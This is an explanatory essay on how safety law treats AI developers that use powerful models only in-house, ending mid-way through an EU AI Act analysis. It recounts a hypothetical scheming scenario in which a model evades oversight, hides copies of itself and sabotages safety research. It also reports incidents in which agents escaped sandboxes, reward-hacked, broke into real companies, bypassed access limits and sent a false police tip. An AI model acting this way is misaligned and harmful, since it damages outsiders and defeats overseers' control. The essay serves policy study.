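# Safety regulation for AI developers that never release a product

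## Which AI developers release nothing, and why do many safety rules wait for a release?

AI safety regulation requires companies to test their AI models, reduce the dangers they find and report to public authorities. A model is a trained program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that answers questions, writes code or carries out tasks. Many of these duties are release-triggered rules, which begin when a developer sells a model, publishes it or makes it available to people outside the company. If a developer lets only its own staff use an advanced model, some or all of these rules never apply, however capable the model is. A few newer laws, such as California's SB 53, are triggered by training instead, so the gap varies from place to place.

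### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

The best-known developer without a release is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses human intelligence. In the founding statement on SSI's website, the founders promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They said that having no ordinary products, and so no "product cycles", would help safety by shielding the company's work from short-term commercial pressure. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, pointed out the day after the launch that they did not explain how the company would pay its bills in the meantime.

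Investors have funded Safe Superintelligence so far. The company announced a first round of $1 billion in September 2024, which its *Updates* (2025) still lists. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*, relying on the Financial Times, reports that a second round raised $2 billion in spring 2025 and valued the company at $32 billion. On 27 July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had also invested. NVIDIA (2026) called the investment "substantial" without giving a sum, but a person briefed on the deal told the Reuters reporter Seetharaman that it was $5 billion in equity.

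Those three rounds total 8 billion dollars, the same figure given in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting firm FutureSearch that also puts the staff at roughly 50. But CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia* says the company had raised about 7 billion before Nvidia's investment, which would bring the total to 12 billion. The lower total looks safer because each of its rounds was reported separately, and because *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) also put the total at 3 billion eight months before the Nvidia deal. Nobody has reported a valuation since the 32 billion of 2025.

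The new money is for computing power. SSI wrote in a post that it would "10x our compute in the next 12 months" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The company has not published how much compute it started with, so outsiders do not know how much ten times that will be.

SSI had still released nothing in late November 2026. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported on 26 August that Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, expected a first model within days, but none came. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found no model, product, paper or public demonstration in the 29 months to mid-November. The firm's longer analysis, which found no model by 25 November, gave a 3 percent chance that SSI would release or announce anything before the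 end of the year and a 40 percent chance that it would show nothing in public through 2028. These are one firm's judgements about a company that says almost nothing. Sutskever, the SSI founder, has also softened the original promise, allowing in the November 2025 interview that even a "straight shot" to superintelligence could involve gradual release. SSI may therefore release late, but a regulator whose powers begin at release would still be unable to act on it for several years.

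### What a developer has before any release

A model starts as a very large set of random numbers. During training, a program gives the model some text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), compares the prediction with the real text, and shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this trillions of times. Later stages reward the model for solving problems or completing tasks. The final numbers are the model's weights, and for practical purposes they are the model. They fit in a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

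Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into this process. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

A model with one trillion weights and 33 trillion tokens of training text would thus need about 6 × 10^12 × 3.3 × 10^13, or roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Lawmakers use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Several laws have a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

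Once a model's weights exist, its developer can use it inside the organisation without having any customers. People in the field call this internal deployment. Staff may have the model write code, design experiments or analyse results. They may also run it as an agent, which works through a long task by itself with access to the company's computers. An unreleased model can therefore be in heavy daily use.

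### Four situations that people call "unreleased"

SSI is a **lab with no product at all**, which is well documented. Any claim that it has a dangerous model, or even a very large one, is conjecture. The company has published no training figures, and FutureSearch doesn't expect it to match the leading models until around June 2030. A lab can also leave this group quickly. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's start-up, had published no model of its own until it released Inkling in July 2026, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported.

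Some labs sell some of their models and keep a stronger one for internal use. Any commercial developer is in this position at least while it tests its next model. For example, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model at the start of April. For about six weeks, employees worked with a model that customers did not know about. Outsiders mostly don't know how large the gap between internal and released models is at other companies at any given time, because each developer decides what to disclose. A company like Anthropic is also in a different legal position from SSI because it has customers, revenue and published safety documents. Regulators already know where to find it, but it is unclear whether its duties extend to the unreleased model.

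When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it made the model available only to selected partners. The company had found that the model could discover and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. It decided against a general release and set up a programme to let defenders repair their software first. The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The programme started with nearly 50 partners and later added about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi could think of only one earlier model that a developer had at first withheld from the public altogether, OpenAI's GPT-2, where the worry was much vaguer.

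Limited first releases have since become more common. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government before its public launch on 9 July 2026. In September the company again started with selected organisations for GPT-6 Astra, but promised paying customers access within days. Anthropic has continued its restricted line. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can buy the current version from 8 dollars per million input tokens, while the general public can buy the same underlying model under the name Fable, with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. A model with a price list and paying users is a product, even if a restricted one, and grouping it with whatever SSI has is misleading. Whether access for chosen partners legally counts as a release depends on the wording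 of each statute.

**A state, military or trading firm might build AI for its own use.** For frontier models, the most capable of their day, this remains conjecture. The argument for taking it seriously is that such bodies have money, can buy or rent the same chips as anyone else, and gain nothing from publicity. A trading firm with a better model than its rivals would have good reason to keep it secret. But in the nearest documented case, the Chinese lab DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and published its models' weights for anyone to download.

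### Why product law begins at the sale

Release-triggered rules take their structure from product law. A kettle manufacturer can build dangerous prototypes without breaking product-safety law, and its duties to the public begin when kettles go on sale. (Workplace law protects its staff in the meantime.) This is sensible for kettles because the people at risk are mostly those who buy the kettle or stand near it. The sale is public, so an inspector can find the seller and take a sample off the shelf. The design is also finished by then, so a test on one kettle holds for the others. Inventors benefit too, since they don't need a permit for each experiment.

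Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* applies this reasoning to AI. It points out that the decision to hold Mythos Preview back was Anthropic's alone. No regulator could have required it, and another company might have chosen differently. The essay proposes letting a regulator test a model before its broad release and pause the release if the risks are unacceptable, much as regulators put banks through stress tests. Until the developer sought a broad release, it could train, test and refine the model without interference. This is a reasonable way to deal with a company that wants to release too early, but it does nothing about a company that never asks to release. The essay also suggests licences for training runs above a compute threshold. These would cover such a company, but they would interfere with the training that the first proposal leaves alone, so the two proposals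 are hard to reconcile.

The part of the kettle reasoning that relies on visible sales fails for a model that only its maker uses. A developer without customers has no advertisements, price list, outside reviewers or disappointed buyers. What the public knows about SSI comes mainly from its fundraising. Before entering its partnership with SSI, NVIDIA got what it described as "rare access into the company's closely guarded research". It got that access because it had chips and money to offer. A safety regulator has neither, and under a rule that applies only on release, it has no legal right to ask for access.

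The assumption about finished products partly fails for unreleased models, because there is no set date for testing them. An outside expert can test an unreleased model, since a copy of its weights from a given day is as testable as any released version. But in-house use tends to begin with early versions, while training continues. Anthropic tried to set a test date for itself with Mythos Preview. Before wider internal use of the model as an agent, the company introduced a 24-hour review of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, covers the review separately. But the most worrying behaviour came to light only afterwards, during monitored internal use, as Anthropic acknowledged and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control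 Risk* stresses. A single test before internal deployment would therefore be worth having but would still miss things. Released models have a milder version of this problem, since developers keep updating them. No law of the kind the essay describes would have required Anthropic's review, and a developer in a greater hurry could have skipped it.

The last assumption, that an AI model can harm only the people who use it, provides the strongest case for waiting. If it holds, a company whose only users are its own staff needs little more than ordinary workplace law. SSI's founders could fairly add that a lab with no customers gives criminals nothing to misuse and has no launch date to rush for. But the assumption fails if a model can harm outsiders without being sold, for example because someone steals its weights or because it acts over the internet. Access controls do not rule this out. Within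 weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, Just Security was citing reports that unauthorised users had got into the model.

Other branches of law apply before anything is sold when making or holding a thing is dangerous. An explosives factory needs a licence before it starts production, and a laboratory that works with dangerous pathogens has to follow containment rules even if it sells nothing. Much of the disagreement over unreleased models is about whether they are more like pathogens, which are dangerous to hold, or more like consumer products such as kettles, which mainly pose a risk once they are sold.

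### Lab Q, an invented developer

SSI is a poor test case for particular laws because the figures that determine whether the laws apply are secret. The comparisons below therefore use an invented company, Lab Q. Its finances resemble SSI's, but its chips, spending and training run are all known.

| | Lab Q (invented) | SSI |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | California only | Palo Alto and Tel Aviv |
| Staff | 80 | about 50 |
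| Money raised | 6 billion dollars | about 8 billion dollars |
| Revenue | none | none |
| Research spending per year | 1.5 billion dollars | not public |
| AI chips | 50,000, rented from one cloud company | not public |
| Largest training run | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | not public |
| Use of the model | by its own staff only, for AI research | not public |

The last row matters most for safety. Lab Q's staff use their one model for automated AI research, which means it does research and engineering work that goes into building better models. Nobody outside the company has ever used it.

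These numbers are realistic. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), so Lab Q has at most half as many. If each of Lab Q's 50,000 chips can perform 10^15 operations per second and training achieves 40 percent of that in practice, together they perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second. The training run then takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. It would pass 10^25 FLOP in less than six days and 10^26 FLOP after 58. At an assumed rent of 2 dollars per chip per hour, the chips cost about 880 million dollars a year, which fits within the research budget. With 6 billion dollars raised and 1.5 billion a year spent on research, Lab Q can operate for about four years before it needs a customer or another investor.

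## What harm can a model do before anyone outside can use it?

Lab Q's model has no outside users, so it cannot mislead a customer or help a criminal who has opened an account. Any harm to outsiders must come another way. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post from January 2025, was one of the first full accounts of how this could happen. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, accepted the product-safety reasoning for cars and toys but argued that merely keeping a powerful model, or using it in-house, can endanger the public. The dangers it named were theft, misuse by employees, and models that pursue goals their developer never intended.

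Three months later Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, published a much longer paper, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). It concentrated on automated AI research and the power a company could gain from it unobserved. Both groups had very little evidence, because companies disclosed almost nothing about internal deployment. The incidents of 2026 have provided evidence for only some of the routes to harm.

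### Theft of the weights

A model can be stolen as soon as its weights exist. Someone could break into the developer's systems, or an employee with access could copy the weights. The thief could then run the model on other chips, where the developer can't monitor it or switch it off, and use it to attack computer systems, work on weapons or build a rival model. METR pointed out in a footnote that this danger is harder to undo than the others. A company can end the risks of using a model by no longer using it, but the weights can still be stolen for as long as they are stored.

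An unreleased model may be more useful to a thief than a finished product. Developers do research with unreleased "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. A thief who took one would have no safeguards to remove. Stix and colleagues say the likely thieves include foreign states, terrorist groups and competitors.

None of the 2026 disclosures discussed below reports stolen weights. The closest event is the reported unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, in which intruders gained access to the model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not copy it. The case for worrying about theft therefore still rests on argument, though the argument is fairly simple and doesn't depend on assumptions about how models behave.

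The risk could be higher or lower for a lab without products than for OpenAI. METR conceded that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to go after something they don't know about. Lab Q also has no public service through which an attacker could probe its systems. But it has only 80 staff to handle security and everything else, its weights sit on a cloud company's machines, and its fundraising has made it widely known that it has something valuable.

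### Misuse by staff or leaders

In the simplest case, an employee uses the company's model for a private purpose, such as attacking a computer system, and no safeguard or colleague stops them. Stix and colleagues also describe a slower method, in which an employee could alter the training data for the next model so that it secretly favours the employee's interests. If each model helps to build its successor, the hidden loyalty could pass through several generations.

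A related weakness is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's request. Anyone who can edit it can change the model's behavior without retraining it. The closest real example in the Apollo report concerns Grok 3, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to press reports that an xAI engineer seemed to confirm, its system prompt at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Outsiders had a chance to notice odd answers because Grok was a public product, a chance they would not have with a model used only inside Lab Q.

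Leaders are harder to guard against than ordinary staff because they control the safeguards. In Apollo's most extreme scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers keep the best model to themselves and use it to produce propaganda, find people's weaknesses and plan operations, eventually against an elected government. With a sufficiently capable model, a handful of people might be able to do what would otherwise require many accomplices, any of whom could refuse to help or reveal the plan.

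The scenario depends on "sufficiently capable" models, meaning ones that outperform the best human experts at political persuasion, military command and cyber operations. Nobody has documented such a model. METR argues more modestly, and more plausibly, that the public probably does not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. If all 80 people at Lab Q can use the model, any of them could misuse it. Restricting access to three people leaves fewer potential misusers but also fewer colleagues who might object, so it does not resolve the problem.

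### Models that act against their developer's wishes

Training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If a model completes a task by a shortcut that its developer did not foresee, and the automatic grader accepts the result, the model becomes more likely to take that shortcut again. Researchers call this reward hacking. When the developer then uses the model as an agent on company machines, the model may get round obstacles in the same way. If those machines have any path to the internet, this can harm people outside the company.

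Stix and colleagues were most concerned about what they call scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers do not share. Their example is a system broadly tasked with improving AI research. It cuts costs, so its developers give it more access. Later, ethics reviews and legal checks slow its work. Each time it quietly gets around one, it makes faster progress, and training rewards the evasion. By the end, it may be hiding copies of itself or sabotaging safety research. This was hypothetical in April 2025, but fifteen months later OpenAI had a case that resembled the early part of the story.

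### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. The tests ran on virtual computers that were supposed to keep the models off the internet, but the models got out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal-only research model comparable in scale to OpenAI's product GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's longer technical report calls this model a prototype that was "not intended for release". GPT-5.6 Sol, which became publicly available the same week, played a smaller part.

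The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of another cloud company. At OpenAI, they gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data.

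| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for others and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to one of the tests, and they let it continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over an internal software service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
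| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity with Hugging Face and informs the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement to the public |

Hugging Face went public about the attack three days before OpenAI's decisive alert. It could tell that an autonomous AI system had attacked it but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Warning signs had appeared in May and June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but they had not reached the people who could have connected them. OpenAI admits that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response.

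The agents were only looking for answers to their test questions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Most of the agents already had the answer that the grader required. They continued the intrusion because a published description of the test had led them to expect a stricter grader. The intrusion did not improve their scores at all.

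This is reward hacking on a large scale, but it falls short of Apollo's scheming scenario because OpenAI's account contains no sign of a long-term plan to escape human control. Some agents wrote, in the reasoning text that models produce before acting, that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and then carried on. Others refused to take part. The evidence supports the narrower worry that an agent focused on finishing its task can do serious damage to strangers along the way.

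The incident also bears out a suspicion Stix and colleagues at Apollo had, that companies would use weaker safeguards internally than in their products. OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards for these tests to measure the models' full capabilities. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal setup, it found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was also not running its monitoring of models' reasoning text during these tests. It calculates that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

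For a lab that never plans a release, the events of May and June matter more than the July tests. The agents first learned to pass messages and reach the internet during training, in experiments with research models that OpenAI did not intend to release. A company such as Lab Q would still have to train its models, even though it might skip pre-launch tests.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore leaves out the missed warnings of the spring and the week after the intrusion, when the agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems.

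### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic found all three incidents in late July, though the earliest dated from April. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

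Anthropic's incidents had a different cause from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models took real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That description fits most of what happened, but it fits Claude Opus 4.7 less well, because in all four of its runs that model recognised that the system was real and continued anyway. An internal research model that Anthropic does not plan to release broke into one company's application, but stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

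Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case that the company's first search had missed. It occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a similar problem in government testing. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

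Those were all tests of hacking ability, where some risk is expected. In October Anthropic disclosed milder cases from a wider range of work. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and described the real-world impact as minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot verify most of that assessment.

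The Philadelphia police have said publicly that their website for unsolved murders received a false tip. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to the police, and the model filled in its form to suggest that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Associated Press). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on sale and had passed whatever checks Anthropic applies before a release. The false tip came from an in-house task that gave the model access to live websites without a clear instruction to stop before submitting anything.

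### Automated AI research out of public sight

The last route works more slowly. If a model speeds up its developer's research, the next model arrives sooner and is better at research, so the one after that arrives sooner still. No single step harms outsiders, but staff may have less time to check each model before using it to build its successor, and governments may find out about new capabilities late or not at all. The other routes also become more dangerous, because a faster developer soon has a more powerful model to lose, misuse or fail to control.

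Stix and colleagues illustrate the effect with a short calculation. They assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so that a developer can reach the same performance with a third of the training compute. They then suppose that an AI researcher raises the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold. After t years,

normal efficiency gain = 3^t

gain with the AI researcher = 9^t

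The second developer makes a normal year's progress in six months, since 9^t = 3 when t = 1/2 year. The Apollo report calls this a tripling of the rate of progress, but by the usual measure of speed it is a doubling, since 9^t = 3^(2t).

By 2026 the ordinary signs of such a change were visible at Anthropic. Its leaders said Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, and its developers were producing eight times as much code as before they had coding agents. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold, which the company also thinks is somewhat high. Employees already had this gain, whatever its true size, before Anthropic announced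 the model.

A better measurement came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked on it for eleven weeks with unusual access to the company. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on model performance, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free in the analysis.

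METR tracked the progress of Anthropic's models with an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. This is almost exactly the speed in Apollo's illustration, though the illustration concerned algorithmic efficiency rather than test scores.

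METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Stix and colleagues at Apollo had warned that a company could speed up through better software alone, without the large chip purchases that outsiders might notice. If METR is right, something like this has begun, and anyone who tracked only Anthropic's computing power would have underestimated its progress.

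The "twice as fast" estimate is less solid than it sounds. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR said the lower figure could mean that the older scores of Anthropic's models are too low, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, while research requires considerable judgement about what to try next. A single doubling of the pace is also not the runaway process that Apollo described, in which every gain speeds up the next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year, so a runaway process remains possible, but this finding does not show that one is happening.

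The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, since publishing research methods would spread the acceleration that worries people, but readers can see only part of the basis for METR's conclusion.

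An earlier case shows why gaps between public and private reports matter. Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR also read, was less certain. That version put the central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, though it agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

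Lab Q uses its model only for this kind of research. With Anthropic's permission, METR could compare the company's recent progress with several years of earlier models, many of them public. Lab Q has trained a single model and published nothing, so if its research doubled in speed next year, no public series of scores would show the change.

### Why a lab with no users might be safer

An unreleased model has no outside users who could misuse it. METR has acknowledged that tests before release prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the wide spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. A lab that never releases anything avoids these harms even without the tests. Holding a model back can also be the cautious choice. Stix and colleagues praise OpenAI for keeping Voice Engine, a speech-generation model it finished in late 2022, in-house for over a year while it worked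 on safeguards.

A lab that never releases a product may also be far behind the leaders, as FutureSearch believes Safe Superintelligence is. Its model would be of little use to a thief or dishonest employee who can already buy or download a better one. For a while, a lagging lab that automated its research would mostly rediscover what others know. Being behind offers less protection against accidents. Breaking into Hugging Face took a very capable model, but Anthropic's models got into real companies by simple, well-known methods, and a small model was able to send a false tip to the police. OpenAI also expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to be about as capable as its own soon.

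It is hard to say whether these labs are more careful, because they publish so little. SSI's founders argue that freedom from product deadlines helps safety, which is plausible. But OpenAI was testing its models in July partly to decide what safeguards they would need at release, and a lab with no release planned can take such tests more slowly or leave them out. Customers also give a company a reason to invest in safety, since an unreliable product loses sales and damages the company's reputation. Stix and colleagues expect this incentive to be weaker for models that only staff use, and add that safeguards often make a model less capable, which gives researchers in a hurry a reason to remove them. After the Hugging Face incident, with customers, journalists and competitors watching, OpenAI paused part of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

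All the documented incidents involve models from companies that sell products. They show that a model can harm strangers before it is released, or even if it never is, since the model mainly responsible at Hugging Face was never going to be a product. They provide very little evidence of how often this would happen at a company like Lab Q. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs in about 141,000, or roughly one in 23,500, but that rate depends on a particular configuration error and on tests that told the models to attack something. A lab with 80 staff probably runs far fewer tests than Anthropic, and so has fewer chances for a rare accident, but it may also have fewer people reading the records.

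The lack of known incidents at labs without products is also weak evidence that none have happened. Anthropic found its cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and two of the organisations it had harmed did not know until it told them. Hugging Face would probably have detected a break-in by Lab Q's agents, as it detected the one in July, but it might have had to wait for Lab Q to come forward to learn whose model was responsible.

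## Does the EU's AI Act cover a model that never reaches the market?

The European Union's AI Act grew out of EU product-safety law. Its duties for the most capable models apply to companies that place such a model on the European market, so they almost certainly don't cover a model used only by staff in California. Lawyers disagree about whether the duties apply if some of the staff using the model work in Europe, and no court has ruled on it.

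The disagreement is about the wording of a few provisions. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the regulation published in EUR-Lex's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the consolidated text of 27 July, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, still has the wording that lawyers were debating in 2025.

### What the text covers

Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the market in the Union, or put AI systems into service there, wherever the providers are based. It also applies to deployers (organisations that use an AI system) located in the Union, and to providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses their system's output in the Union.

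A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks well, as every frontier model can. An AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, is a model together with its software, tools and permissions. These definitions are shortened from Article 3.

| Term | Meaning in Article 3 |
|---|---|
| Provider | Anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model and places it on the market, or puts the system into service, under their own name |
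| Placing on the market | First making a system or model available on the Union market, which means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free |
| Putting into service | Supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union" |
| General-purpose AI model | A model with significant generality that can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many applications, except a model used for research, development or prototyping before its placing on the market |

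A developer can come under the AI Act by putting a system into service, which the Act defines to include own use. A bank in Lyon that builds a tool to screen its own job applicants is therefore covered even if it never sells the tool. The Act has no equivalent term for models, so on the face of the text, a developer that never places its model on the market is not a provider of that model.

The Act's duties on AI systems mostly depend on what a system is for, and the strictest apply to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. AI research is not a listed use, and these duties do not deal with stolen weights or agents that break into other companies. The duties aimed at catastrophic risk are in Chapter V and apply to models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP presents "systemic risk", and Article 55 requires its provider to test it, assess and reduce the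 risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Whether these duties cover a model that its developer uses only in-house depends on whether such a model can count as placed on the market.

The closest thing to an answer in the Act is recital 97. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, in which the lawmakers explain what they meant. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create or cancel a duty by itself. According to recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". But the duties on models "should in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural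 persons.

Three exclusions in Article 2 narrow the Act's scope. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. A defence ministry could therefore keep such a system outside the Act permanently, but a secretive trading firm could not rely on this exclusion. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models built and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service, although the Act still covers tests in real-world conditions.

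### The argument that in-house use counts

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out the fullest case for coverage. Matteo Pistillo works at Apollo Research and co-wrote its earlier report on internal deployment. The main argument about models has four steps:

1. A company that lets its staff in the EU use its AI system puts that system into service, because own use is enough.
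2. A frontier model is of little use in-house until the company builds it into a system. To do AI research, for example, it needs access to code, chips and data.
3. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has thereby placed the model on the market.
4. The duties on models therefore apply from the start of in-house use.

If this argument is right, the Act covers nearly all working models. The argument's second step is well supported, because the in-house models in the 2026 incidents were running as agents with tools and network access, which makes them parts of systems in any ordinary sense.

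Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would have a perverse result, since the Act would cover an in-house tool built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on a frontier model. The result is less perverse than it sounds, because if that reading removed only the duties on models, a frontier model that screened job applicants would still be part of a system subject to the duties on hiring systems.

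Andrš (2026) gave companies a similar warning in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published in the online journal Lawfare in September. She writes that they cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. She starts from the internal research model in the Hugging Face incident, and considers the question especially important for AI that builds its own successors, since that work often happens entirely inside the developer.

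The third step is the weakest, because it rests on a recital. Pistillo cites a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that a recital may help interpret a rule. But elsewhere in the memorandum he rejects a broad reading of the research exclusion that relies on recital 109, because a recital cannot depart from an article. The same principle limits how far he can rely on recital 97. Article 2(1) mentions "putting into service" for systems but omits it for models a few words later, and a court could easily treat the omission as deliberate. Pistillo suggests that the lawmakers may have seen no need to add it, but presents this as speculation.

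A second argument for coverage does not depend on the recital. Supplying something "in the course of a commercial activity" need not mean selling it. Pistillo points out that a 2023 EU regulation on products linked to deforestation uses the phrase to include use in a trader's own business. On that reading, a company whose European staff work with its model might have placed the model on the market directly. Pistillo doubts this, and the doubts seem justified. The reading would remove almost all the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The Act also refers to own use "in the Union" in one definition but to use "on the Union market" in the other. And "market" is an odd word to use when nobody outside the company can get the model.

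### The argument that it does not

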